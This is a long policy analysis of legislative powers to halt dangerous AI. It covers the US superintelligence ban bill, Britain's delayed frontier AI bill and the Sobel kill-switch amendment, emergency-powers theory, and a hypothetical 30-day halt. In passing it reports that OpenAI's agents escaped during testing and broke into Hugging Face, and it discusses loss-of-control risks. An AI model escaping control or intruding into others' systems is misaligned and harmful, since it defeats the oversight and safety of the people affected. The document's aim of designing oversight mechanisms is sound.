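Congress has not turned these promises into an automatic pause. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would have to decide to act, and the suspension would not affect other companies' models. The precursor clause in the Sanders-Casar bill is a sort of capability trigger, but today's models probably already meet it.

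### The case for and against a ban

The main argument for a ban is that if a superintelligent system escaped human control, Congress could not fix the problem with a later law. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, supports the bill and considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supports it and thinks superintelligence could go either extremely well or extremely badly. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several other employees of AI companies also signed a statement of support.

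Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts much of this reasoning but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he acknowledges that a pause of several years may be necessary and repeats his 2023 call for an AI agency. He was responding to the September 3 announcement, which used a broader definition. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, also declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

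The legal difference between Marcus and the sponsors is smaller than the word "permanent" suggests, because Congress can repeal any statute. It ended the "permanent" government monopoly on atomic energy after eight years. Under a ban, people who think superintelligence has become safe must win a vote in Congress to lift it, whereas when a temporary pause runs out, people who think superintelligence is still dangerous may have to win a vote to extend it. Because an error could be irreversible, there is a good case for putting the burden on those who think superintelligence is safe, provided that the ban covers only systems that are really superintelligent.

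President Trump's objection is about competition with other countries. The day before Sanders and Casar released their text, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. The Washington Examiner opposed Sanders's call for a moratorium on similar grounds in its editorial *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, arguing that no serious analyst believes China is considering a pause. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own appetite for risk, which is a fair answer to those who prefer voluntary commitments but does not address the objection about China.

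The case for a unilateral American ban depends largely on whether anyone could control a superintelligence after building it. If the first to build one could control it, stopping alone might give a rival a decisive advantage. If nobody could, a country would gain nothing by finishing first. An American ban would still not be sufficient, since a system built in China could threaten Americans too, but if the United States is as far ahead as Trump claims, stopping American labs would delay superintelligence at least until others caught up.

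The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Some industry leaders have said they would welcome a joint halt. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and in February Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, which aims to prevent superintelligence at home and abroad. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law there.

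Enforcement would be easier against large companies than against everyone else, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can look for. The ban on possessing models with precursor traits would be much harder to enforce, because anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep it on an ordinary hard drive. Scher (2025) judges in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an agreement along these lines would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, though new methods could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist.

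Libertarian critics emphasize what the public would lose. Reason (2026), in a piece on the data center bill, argues that unsubsidized AI companies make money only by offering customers something worth more than its price, so the benefits do not all go to the owners. That is a reasonable objection to Sanders's claim that ordinary people would gain little, but a less convincing answer to safety concerns. A sale can benefit both parties and still endanger a third, such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the July break-in.

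The size of the loss would depend on the drafting. The pause would not apply to smaller, specialized systems, which may be why Casar spoke hopefully about medicine. But a model that designs proteins for vaccines may also help someone design a toxin. If that counts as uplift for biological weapons, the precursor clause would ban the model whatever its size.

### Public support and the debate record

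When the data center bill was made public on March 25, Sanders complained that AI had received "far too little serious discussion" in Washington, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Outside Washington, more than 100 communities had by then enacted their own moratoria on data centers, and legislators in 12 states were pursuing statewide ones. Those debates show considerable concern about electricity and land, but they are only indirect evidence of views on superintelligence.

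The public had only a summary of the Sanders-Casar bill for twenty days before the text was released, and the definition of superintelligence changed in between. Some of the best-known reactions, including Marcus's, therefore concern wording that Congress never received. The halting power has at least been debated directly, because it is the whole point of the bill, though mostly in press calls, newsletters and interviews. Neither chamber had voted on either bill by early December, and Cappelletti thought the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. If enacted, the ban would stay in force without renewal.

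Sanders wanted the subject raised in the midterm campaign, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The new Democratic majority in the House is weak evidence of support for a ban, because voters did not choose between candidates on this issue alone.

Polls measure opinion on AI more directly, but their results depend heavily on wording. The 2026 poll that Lieu's office cited concerned only a guaranteed shutdown capability. A person could want every model to have an off switch and still want companies to keep building new ones. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines supporters of a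 conditional pause with supporters of a permanent ban, and Marcus and the sponsors disagree about which of the two to choose.

Legislators have to decide what counts as superhuman and whether a student should go to prison for keeping a downloaded model, while poll respondents do not. A committee can question witnesses who disagree, narrow a definition that covers too much, and make members vote on the result. A respondent who supports a ban may change their mind on learning that it covers the chatbot they use at work, and others may become more supportive after hearing what happened at Hugging Face. Congress can use a poll to judge whether a hearing would have an audience, but not to decide where to draw the line between a useful model and an illegal one.

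## The United Kingdom's delayed frontier AI bill

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 its government had not published a bill containing them. Parliament has nevertheless discussed a power to halt dangerous AI, largely because the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add one to a cybersecurity bill.

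### Two years of postponement

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of July 17, which set out plans for the parliamentary session, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill in preparation that would address the public-safety risks of frontier AI while supporting innovation. According to the Guardian, companies would have had to hand over their models for government testing. That requirement alone would not have let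 ministers stop a model.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. The government said it was still refining its proposals and would consult the public. In June the Guardian reported a further delay, to the parliamentary session due to start in 2026, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also dealt with copyright.

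The new session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill. On July 16, a minister told the Lords that the best approach was "context-specific regulation" for each sector and that the government would legislate where it needed to, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had earlier explained the delay by saying it needed more time to write a general law, but now it doubted that Britain needed one.

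Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and his government disbanded the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the bill (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). He also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

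### Testing a model without the power to stop it

Britain has one of the world's leading public bodies for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Developers give it access voluntarily. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Cooperation seems to have improved since. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

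But even full access would not let the institute stop a model. If its staff discovered the day before a launch that a model could shut down power grids, they could warn the developer and advise ministers, but they could not delay the launch. Ritchie makes this point in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, in response to those who think the institute already provides enough protection. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, agrees that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British policy.

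In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. Britain now has nearly the opposite problem with frontier AI, because the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no statute to enforce. On the same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but a developer that disagreed could ignore him.

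### What Sobel's clause would have done

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centers. Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment to it, new clause 12, which would have let the government write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". The clause did not itself create the power to halt anything, and ministers could have accepted it without ever writing the regulations.

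If they had written them, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system it ran, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Under the text in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- the security or operation of a relevant network had been compromised
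- an AI system used or deployed by a data center had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

If criminals had used a model running in London to break into hospital networks, and engineers had noticed before any ward lost its systems, the minister could have acted, because the power required an existing compromise but did not require a catastrophe to have happened yet. If a terrorist group had used the same model to design a virus, the minister probably could not have acted, however strong the evidence, because designing a virus does not require breaking into a network. Canada's cessation clause might have covered that case.

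The clause would also have excluded most models in development. An AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A lab training an unreleased model in a London data center would have met neither condition, but Sobel told the Commons that his amendment covered the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The clause mentions superintelligence only in a list of dangers that ministers would have had to cover in a report to Parliament every six months, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that it could have become the first law to define the term.

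The clause's practical requirements were better. Data centers would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular drills. Unlike the US AI Kill Switch Act, the clause also covered restarting. Before restarting, a data center would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

The secure channel matters because attackers could target the shutdown mechanism. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, warned in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that they might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order. Drills could expose some of these weaknesses before an emergency.

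A data center operator that broke the rules on equipment and drills would have committed an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that such an offence had happened or might be about to, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves. They would then have had to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation.

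The text attached this right to the enforcement powers, not to the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed at once might therefore have had only ordinary judicial review, with no express right to compensation, while one that officials had to force to comply could have asked for both review and compensation. Similarly, the offence covered breaches of the operating rules but did not clearly cover refusal to obey the shutdown order. The regulations could have fixed both problems, but Parliament would have done better to settle them in the clause.

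Shutting down an entire data center could also have cut off customers with no connection to the dangerous model, possibly including the hospitals under attack. The clause allowed a narrower order against one AI system but did not require the minister to prefer it. Shutting down a data center in London would also not have stopped a model running in Virginia.

### The government's answer

Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent had signed the amendment by June 3, 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated it on June 16 together with more than fifteen other new clauses, on subjects ranging from food supply to election security. Several members worried about remote shutdowns by other countries. One described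 how Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in buses imported from China, and another cited the US order that had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 four days earlier.

The bill was in the Lords the next day without Sobel's clause. When asked in May whether the bill needed changes to deal with advanced AI, a minister had said that it already covered data centers and that the government would keep the matter under review.

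The escape of OpenAI's agents in July revived the idea. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers, calling the powers a "vital safety net". Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. But he argued that Britain also had to rely less on foreign technology companies, because otherwise those companies and their governments would have a kill switch too.

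On October 12 the government said it would explore using the bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. A week later it tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation would follow.

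In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a broader power. The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalize those that refused. A developer could come under the rules as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. This would make the institute's voluntary access partly compulsory. But it is still mainly a power to investigate, and the MPs' committee still listed the power to stop as a gap in its November 18 report.

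### What ministers could do without a new law

Sobel told the Commons that there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data center. Britain has no dedicated power or equipment for this, but ministers would have some recourse under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services, energy supplies or communications.

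The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be urgently needed to prevent or control its effects, and must be proportionate to them. Existing law must also be too slow or too weak. Regulations that meet these conditions can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, such as allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay. They soon lapse unless Parliament approves them.

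Ministers could probably order the data center to turn off the London model attacking hospitals. The Act does not mention AI, but it defines an emergency by the damage, whatever technology causes it. It would therefore also cover the terrorist group designing a virus, if an attack was about to happen.

British emergency powers would be much less useful before a model is released. If the AI Security Institute found that a model due out in six weeks could guide a novice through making a virus, ministers would struggle to show that a disaster was imminent. The developer would probably also be in California, where British emergency regulations do not apply. Ministers could perhaps make British internet providers block the service, but people elsewhere could still use it. If the developer planned to publish the weights, a British order would not keep them off the internet.

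The Act also does nothing to prepare data centers for an order. Officials might have to draft regulations overnight for an operator that had never practiced isolating one customer's model and might not know which machines it was using. Disobeying would be an offence, but the regulations could not set a prison sentence of more than three months. Sobel's equipment and drills would therefore be useful even if the legal power to order a shutdown already existed.

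Ministers have been reluctant to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. During the COVID-19 pandemic they relied on existing public health law and a new statute, arguing that there was time for Parliament to legislate. A fast cyberattack would be closer to the emergencies the Act was written for, but a minister using these powers for the first time would have to persuade the courts that a software failure met every condition.

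Other legislation offers only partial help. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator can ask a court to block some online services that break their duties, but those duties concern harmful content rather than attacks on power grids. Part 4 of the cyber bill would let the government issue national security directions to the companies the bill regulates. Because these include data centers, such a direction might be a quicker way to isolate a model running in Britain.

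### Whether to wait

The case for waiting is that a law written too early may target the wrong thing. A bill passed in 2024 would probably have focused on testing models before release. It might have done little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing them. Rules for each sector can also reflect how a hospital or a bank uses AI.

Britain also has an economic reason for caution, because it depends on American and Chinese models. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and the figures are weak evidence of how a narrow emergency power would affect releases.

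The opposite argument is that a government without a law will have to improvise in an emergency. In March 2020 Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within six days of its introduction, with a single day in the Commons. Members had little chance to examine powers that affected the whole country. An AI emergency could leave even less time. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

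Ordinary legislation is also slow. In a Lords debate on June 4, a speaker warned against repeating the history of the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The cyber bill has taken more than five years to develop, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin (2026)).

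The concern that rules will become outdated is a good reason to keep compute thresholds and testing methods out of the main statute. It is a much weaker reason to omit a halting power, because Parliament can define the trigger by its consequences, as it did in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and leave the technical details to regulations. A delay in writing those regulations would then matter less, since ministers could still act in an emergency.

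### Debates with and without a bill

Nobody outside government has seen a text of the promised AI bill, so Parliament has never examined its definitions or voted on its powers, but it has held several debates on the subject. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) helped organize one on AI safety in December 2025, in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. The Lords held their short debate the following June, and peers questioned a minister in July. One complained that the government seemed to be waiting and seeing, whereas "AI also sees, but it does not wait". Members can use such debates to show that they want action, but they cannot test whether a trigger is too broad without a text.

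Sobel's clause, whose sole purpose was to create the halting power, gave Parliament a text to discuss. It became public in May 2026, a few weeks before the June 16 debate, but members also had to discuss many unrelated amendments in that debate. The power had no expiry date. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House, but the order would have remained in force even without members' approval.

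The government's own AI clause received less scrutiny. Smith complains that it arrived at the last stage for substantial changes and that Monday, October 26, a week after ministers tabled it, would probably be the only real chance to examine it. A week is very little time to consider a power over companies around the world. Smith's headline is a little unfair, though, in saying that the government was "quietly" seeking powers, since ministers had announced a week before tabling the clause that they were considering changes to the bill. The bill returned to the Commons on November 24, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

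The MPs' committee took evidence on the missing power to stop a model, treated it separately from access, incident reporting and liability, and recommended how to fill each gap. The government could use that work to draft a bill, which would give Parliament a text to amend before an emergency.

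## Keeping legislative control after the power is granted

The democratic case for authorizing emergency action in advance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous AI system may do its damage before a legislature can pass a law.
2. Without a statute, the executive will stretch some other law or do nothing.
3. Legislators write better rules in calm than in a crisis.
4. Legislatures should therefore pass a halting power now.

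### Testing the argument

Governments have usually legislated after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the FAA was created in response to the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. They argue that reacting may be too late if an AI system escapes human control. Frightened legislatures can move quickly, as Britain's did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, but even that could be too slow. A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and Hugging Face had fought off OpenAI's agents before anyone knew whose they were. The argument is weaker for dangers that build up over months, such as models' growing ability to do AI research, because Congress has time to deal with those by ordinary law.

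The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports the second premise, but some scholars think improvising is the lesser evil. The law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested that officials in a real emergency may do better to break the law openly and face the public's judgment afterward, because stretching the law sets precedents for later governments. Ackerman (2004) replies in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay on terrorism, that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more fear and never stop. AI adds a practical difficulty, because a company would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that officials admitted was illegal.

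Officials can still improvise after Congress passes a statute. A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that Ackerman's scheme would not stop them from using other legal authorities. If Congress enacted a halting power with many safeguards, a Commerce Secretary could ignore it and send another export-control letter. Legislators could prevent this by making the new law the only way to halt a commercial model on safety grounds. Even without such a clause, judges might be less receptive to improvised claims of authority once the statute existed. Ackerman thinks that if Congress had passed his framework before September 11, 2001, the president could not plausibly have claimed the power to hold Jose Padilla, an American citizen, indefinitely in a military prison.

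Debating emergency powers calmly, before an emergency, has its own weaknesses. Legislators have to guess what the emergency will look like, and those unworried by a danger may never read the clause on it. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticize the "strict" view that constitutional limits should apply in full during an emergency. They doubt that fear generally makes official decisions worse, or that emergency powers only grow. They later argued that judges should uphold almost any emergency measure that has a rational basis, because the executive is faster and better informed.

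The record after September 11 is some evidence against them. Ackerman notes that Congress passed the Patriot Act by overwhelming margins, although 198 members of the same House sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least half of the fifteen issues it scored. Those members may have judged the threat serious, but many seem to have voted for powers they would normally have resisted.

The case for deference is also much stronger on the first day than in the third week, when officials have had time to test their fears, as they had with Fable 5. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. Judges can apply that rule only if officials have to explain what the emergency is, and Lutnick's letter did not explain it.

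Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, raises a different difficulty, that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. If politicians grab power in a panic, they may also repeal the law meant to restrain them. But repeal would require them to win a vote, whereas without such a law they can simply act.

Vermeule (2008) describes a "rational legislature" as one that updates its view of a risk as the evidence changes and delegates new power accordingly. Such a legislature might wait for more evidence about AI. It could also grant a narrow power now with an expiry date, so that members have to look at the evidence again. Granting the narrow power now seems better to me than waiting, but only if the checks on it work.

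### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would let the executive act alone for at most a week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Later extensions would last two months each and need 60 percent support the first time, 70 percent the second and 80 percent from then on. In a full Senate, 41 members could block the first of these extensions, 31 the second and 21 any later one.

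The rising threshold forces a new debate every two months and gives the opposition a veto if the government exploits the emergency. Ackerman also expects presidents to be more cautious when they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can first extend an emergency by a simple majority for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly. Ackerman saw a weakness in this, because the governing party then held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency alone.

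The scheme fits terrorism better than it fits a faulty machine. The 737 MAX grounding lasted twenty months. If each extension had lasted two months, Congress would have had to vote ten times, and the last seven votes would have needed 80 percent. Ackerman expects the public's need for reassurance to fade after an attack, but a design fault or a model's ability to help someone make a virus would persist. After the first few weeks, a halt aimed at one model should probably move into an ordinary procedure where engineers and judges examine evidence, as in the FAA's certification process.

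A fixed end date can make emergency powers expire while the emergency continues. Poland limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with a single 60-day extension, and Ackerman warns that ending the state of emergency regardless of conditions invites officials to break the law. The 45-day limit in Anthropic's draft bill could carry a similar risk.

His proposals on information are easier to apply to AI. Opposition members would hold a majority on the oversight committees and have immediate access to every document. In a presidential system, "opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. The committees would report to their colleagues before each vote and decide what to make public. This would suit evidence about an AI model, which may include state secrets and details that would help someone misuse the model. It might also have helped in 1946,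 when Congress legislated without knowing about the Quebec Agreement.

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) found the outlines of Ackerman's scheme vague. The scheme also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Ackerman concedes that a constitutional amendment is out of reach and proposes a statute instead, but *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) cites the traditional principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. If a 2027 law required 60 percent to extend a halt, a simple majority in 2028 could pass a new law extending the halt anyway. The higher threshold would still matter politically, because members would have to explain why they were bypassing it.

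### Approval, expiry and inquiry in Britain and Canada

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. Ministers can make new regulations, but Parliament must vote on those too. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days. The two Houses can also cancel or amend the regulations by resolution, and the courts can strike them down for violating human rights. No government has yet used these powers, so nobody knows how closely members would examine regulations they had to approve within a week.

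Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, which has been tested in practice, requires the government to ask both Houses within seven sitting days to confirm a declaration of emergency. A vote against it in either House ends the emergency. A "public order emergency" expires after 30 days unless the government renews it. The government must also show Parliament its emergency orders within two sitting days, or send them to a parliamentary review committee if they are secret.

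On February 14, 2022, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency over protests and blockades by truckers and others opposed to COVID-19 rules. It banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 to 151. The government revoked it two days later while the Senate was still debating, so the Senate never voted. As with the order against Anthropic, the emergency ended before the checks on it were complete.

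The Act requires an inquiry however long the emergency lasts. The inquiry must begin within 60 days of the emergency's end and report to Parliament within 360. Justice Paul Rouleau questioned ministers, including Trudeau, in public, and concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. The government chose the commissioner and refused to disclose the legal advice it had relied on. Ackerman's version, an inquest by a legislative committee with an opposition majority, would make that kind of refusal harder. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge disagreed with Rouleau and found the declaration unreasonable. A ruling almost two years after the declaration can guide the next government, but it comes too late for a company that needs its model back within a month.

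The Act would be poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous model. A public order emergency requires a threat such as espionage or serious political violence. A model that escaped by accident might instead justify a public welfare emergency, which lasts 90 days and lets the government requisition property, perhaps including a data center.

### Why Congress cannot keep a simple veto

The British Parliament can cancel an emergency regulation without anyone else's consent. Congress once had similar powers under many statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let either chamber reverse an executive decision by resolution. Officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country, and the House voted to overturn their decision.

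The Court ruled seven to two against the House. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that overturning the decision was a legislative act, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White objected that this was too rigid for modern government, in which agencies make much of the law, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*.

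According to Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*, the Court also held that the veto clause was severable, so it struck out the veto and left the rest of the law in force. The executive therefore kept the power Congress had granted, without the check that may have persuaded members to grant it. If Congress let the Commerce Secretary halt AI models "unless either chamber objects", a court would probably strike out the objection clause and leave the Secretary's power in place.

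An expiry date lets Congress end a halt without passing a new law that the president could veto. If a statute allows a halt for seven days, and longer only if Congress approves, the order lapses under the law already enacted unless Congress votes to extend it. Declared national emergencies currently follow the opposite rule and continue unless Congress can overcome a veto. Congress should also guarantee a vote on any extension, since otherwise a few leaders could end a justified halt by keeping the extension off the agenda.

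### What the AI laws leave out

Existing AI laws contain very few of these checks. For the survey of forty instruments, Perez gathered laws and international agreements whose main task is to govern AI, along with technical standards and developers' own safety frameworks. The sample excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Perez recorded whether each instrument lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to stop, or requires developers to build in the capacity to stop. Seven do at least one of these in binding terms:

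| Law | Who can or must act | Main trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, national authorities, companies using the system | Breach or risk | Supply of a model or system, or a company's own use |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developer and licensee | Licensee disables required labels on AI content | Licensee's use |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Provider, regulators | Illegal content, refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances | Output or service |
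| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider, regulators | Major security threat or refusal to correct violations | Service |
| South Korea's informatization law | Any central agency, through the company | Imminent harm to life or body | Running system |
| South Korea's AI law (2026) | Science minister | Breach of safety duties | The violation, possibly the service |
| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | Developer, provider, state agencies | Serious incident | Running system |

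The count depends partly on how Perez treats similar laws. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state statutes on companion chatbots, none of which requires a chatbot to end a conversation. Counting them as one would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share of instruments with binding rules from 17.5 to 25 percent. The survey is good evidence of how little legislators have written specifically for stopping AI, but it does not cover everything a government could do, because it excludes general-purpose powers such as export controls and the Civil Contingencies Act.

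Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Like the American shutdown bill, the law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. However, officials can request the suspension of a system that was already running when the law took effect if it poses a risk of serious harm.

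The rules on restarting are the weakest part, since no instrument specifies who may authorize a restart or on what evidence. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that term. It requires companies to notify one another and the authorities about problems, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

Perez proposes emergency orders that give reasons and expire after a short period unless the government again shows that they are necessary. Each order would state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the developer has met them. The orders could also bind cloud providers and the services that connect an AI agent to its tools. All these companies would need a joint plan in advance and a way to verify that a stop command is genuine. Perez does not specify who should decide whether the government has made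 its case for renewal, but the legislature is a reasonable choice for a short emergency order.

### A 30-day halt, day by day

Suppose Congress combined these checks in one law. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model on reasonable grounds to believe it posed a serious risk of imminent, severe harm. The order would lapse after seven days unless both chambers approved it by joint resolution, and even with approval it would lapse after 30 days. A second order over the same danger would need a 60 percent vote in each chamber. A court would have to hear any challenge within two days, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act sets no such deadline.

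On day 1, government testers find a bypass that lets a novice get working instructions for a dangerous virus from a publicly available commercial model. The Secretary orders the developer to suspend access and forbids it to publish the weights, which it had planned to do next month. Hospitals get three days to switch to an older model. Under the order, the developer can restore access once the bypass and close variants of it fail in tests by an independent laboratory.

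**Day 2.** The Secretary publishes the reasons without describing the bypass, and sends the full evidence to an oversight committee with an opposition majority.

**Day 3.** The developer goes to court, arguing that rival models give the same answers.

On day 5, a judge reads the evidence in private. The government has tested two rivals, and neither gives usable instructions. The judge leaves the halt in place but strikes out a clause that barred the developer's foreign employees from working on the repair.

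On day 7, the House approves the order by 251 to 170 and the Senate by 61 to 36, and the president signs the resolution. If either chamber had voted no or not voted, the order would have lapsed at midnight.

**Day 12.** The developer submits a new safeguard.

**Day 15.** The laboratory reports that a reworded version of the bypass still works in one attempt out of twenty.

**Day 21.** A second repair passes. Vetted customers regain access the next day, and everyone else does on Day 25.

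On day 30, the ban on publishing the weights is about to expire. The repair would not protect published weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguard. The Secretary asks for a second order, and senators vote 57 to 41 in favor. That 58 percent majority is too small, so the request fails and the developer may publish at midnight.

The seven-day rule worked well for access to the service, which the government could have suspended again if the model had come back too early. The 60 percent rule let a minority of senators permit publication of the weights, which is irreversible. Congress could treat publication differently by requiring the Secretary to seek a judge's approval before Day 30 to extend a ban on it. The judge would have to rule by a fixed date, the order would stay in force until the ruling, and the government would have to prove the danger. That would also come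 closer to what *Freedman* requires of a licensing system, if courts decide that publishing weights is speech.

Under Canada's timetable, an inquiry would have to begin by Day 90 and report by Day 390. It could compare what the Secretary knew on Day 1 with what the testers had learned by Day 15. Congress could use that comparison to tighten or loosen the trigger when the power itself came up for renewal.
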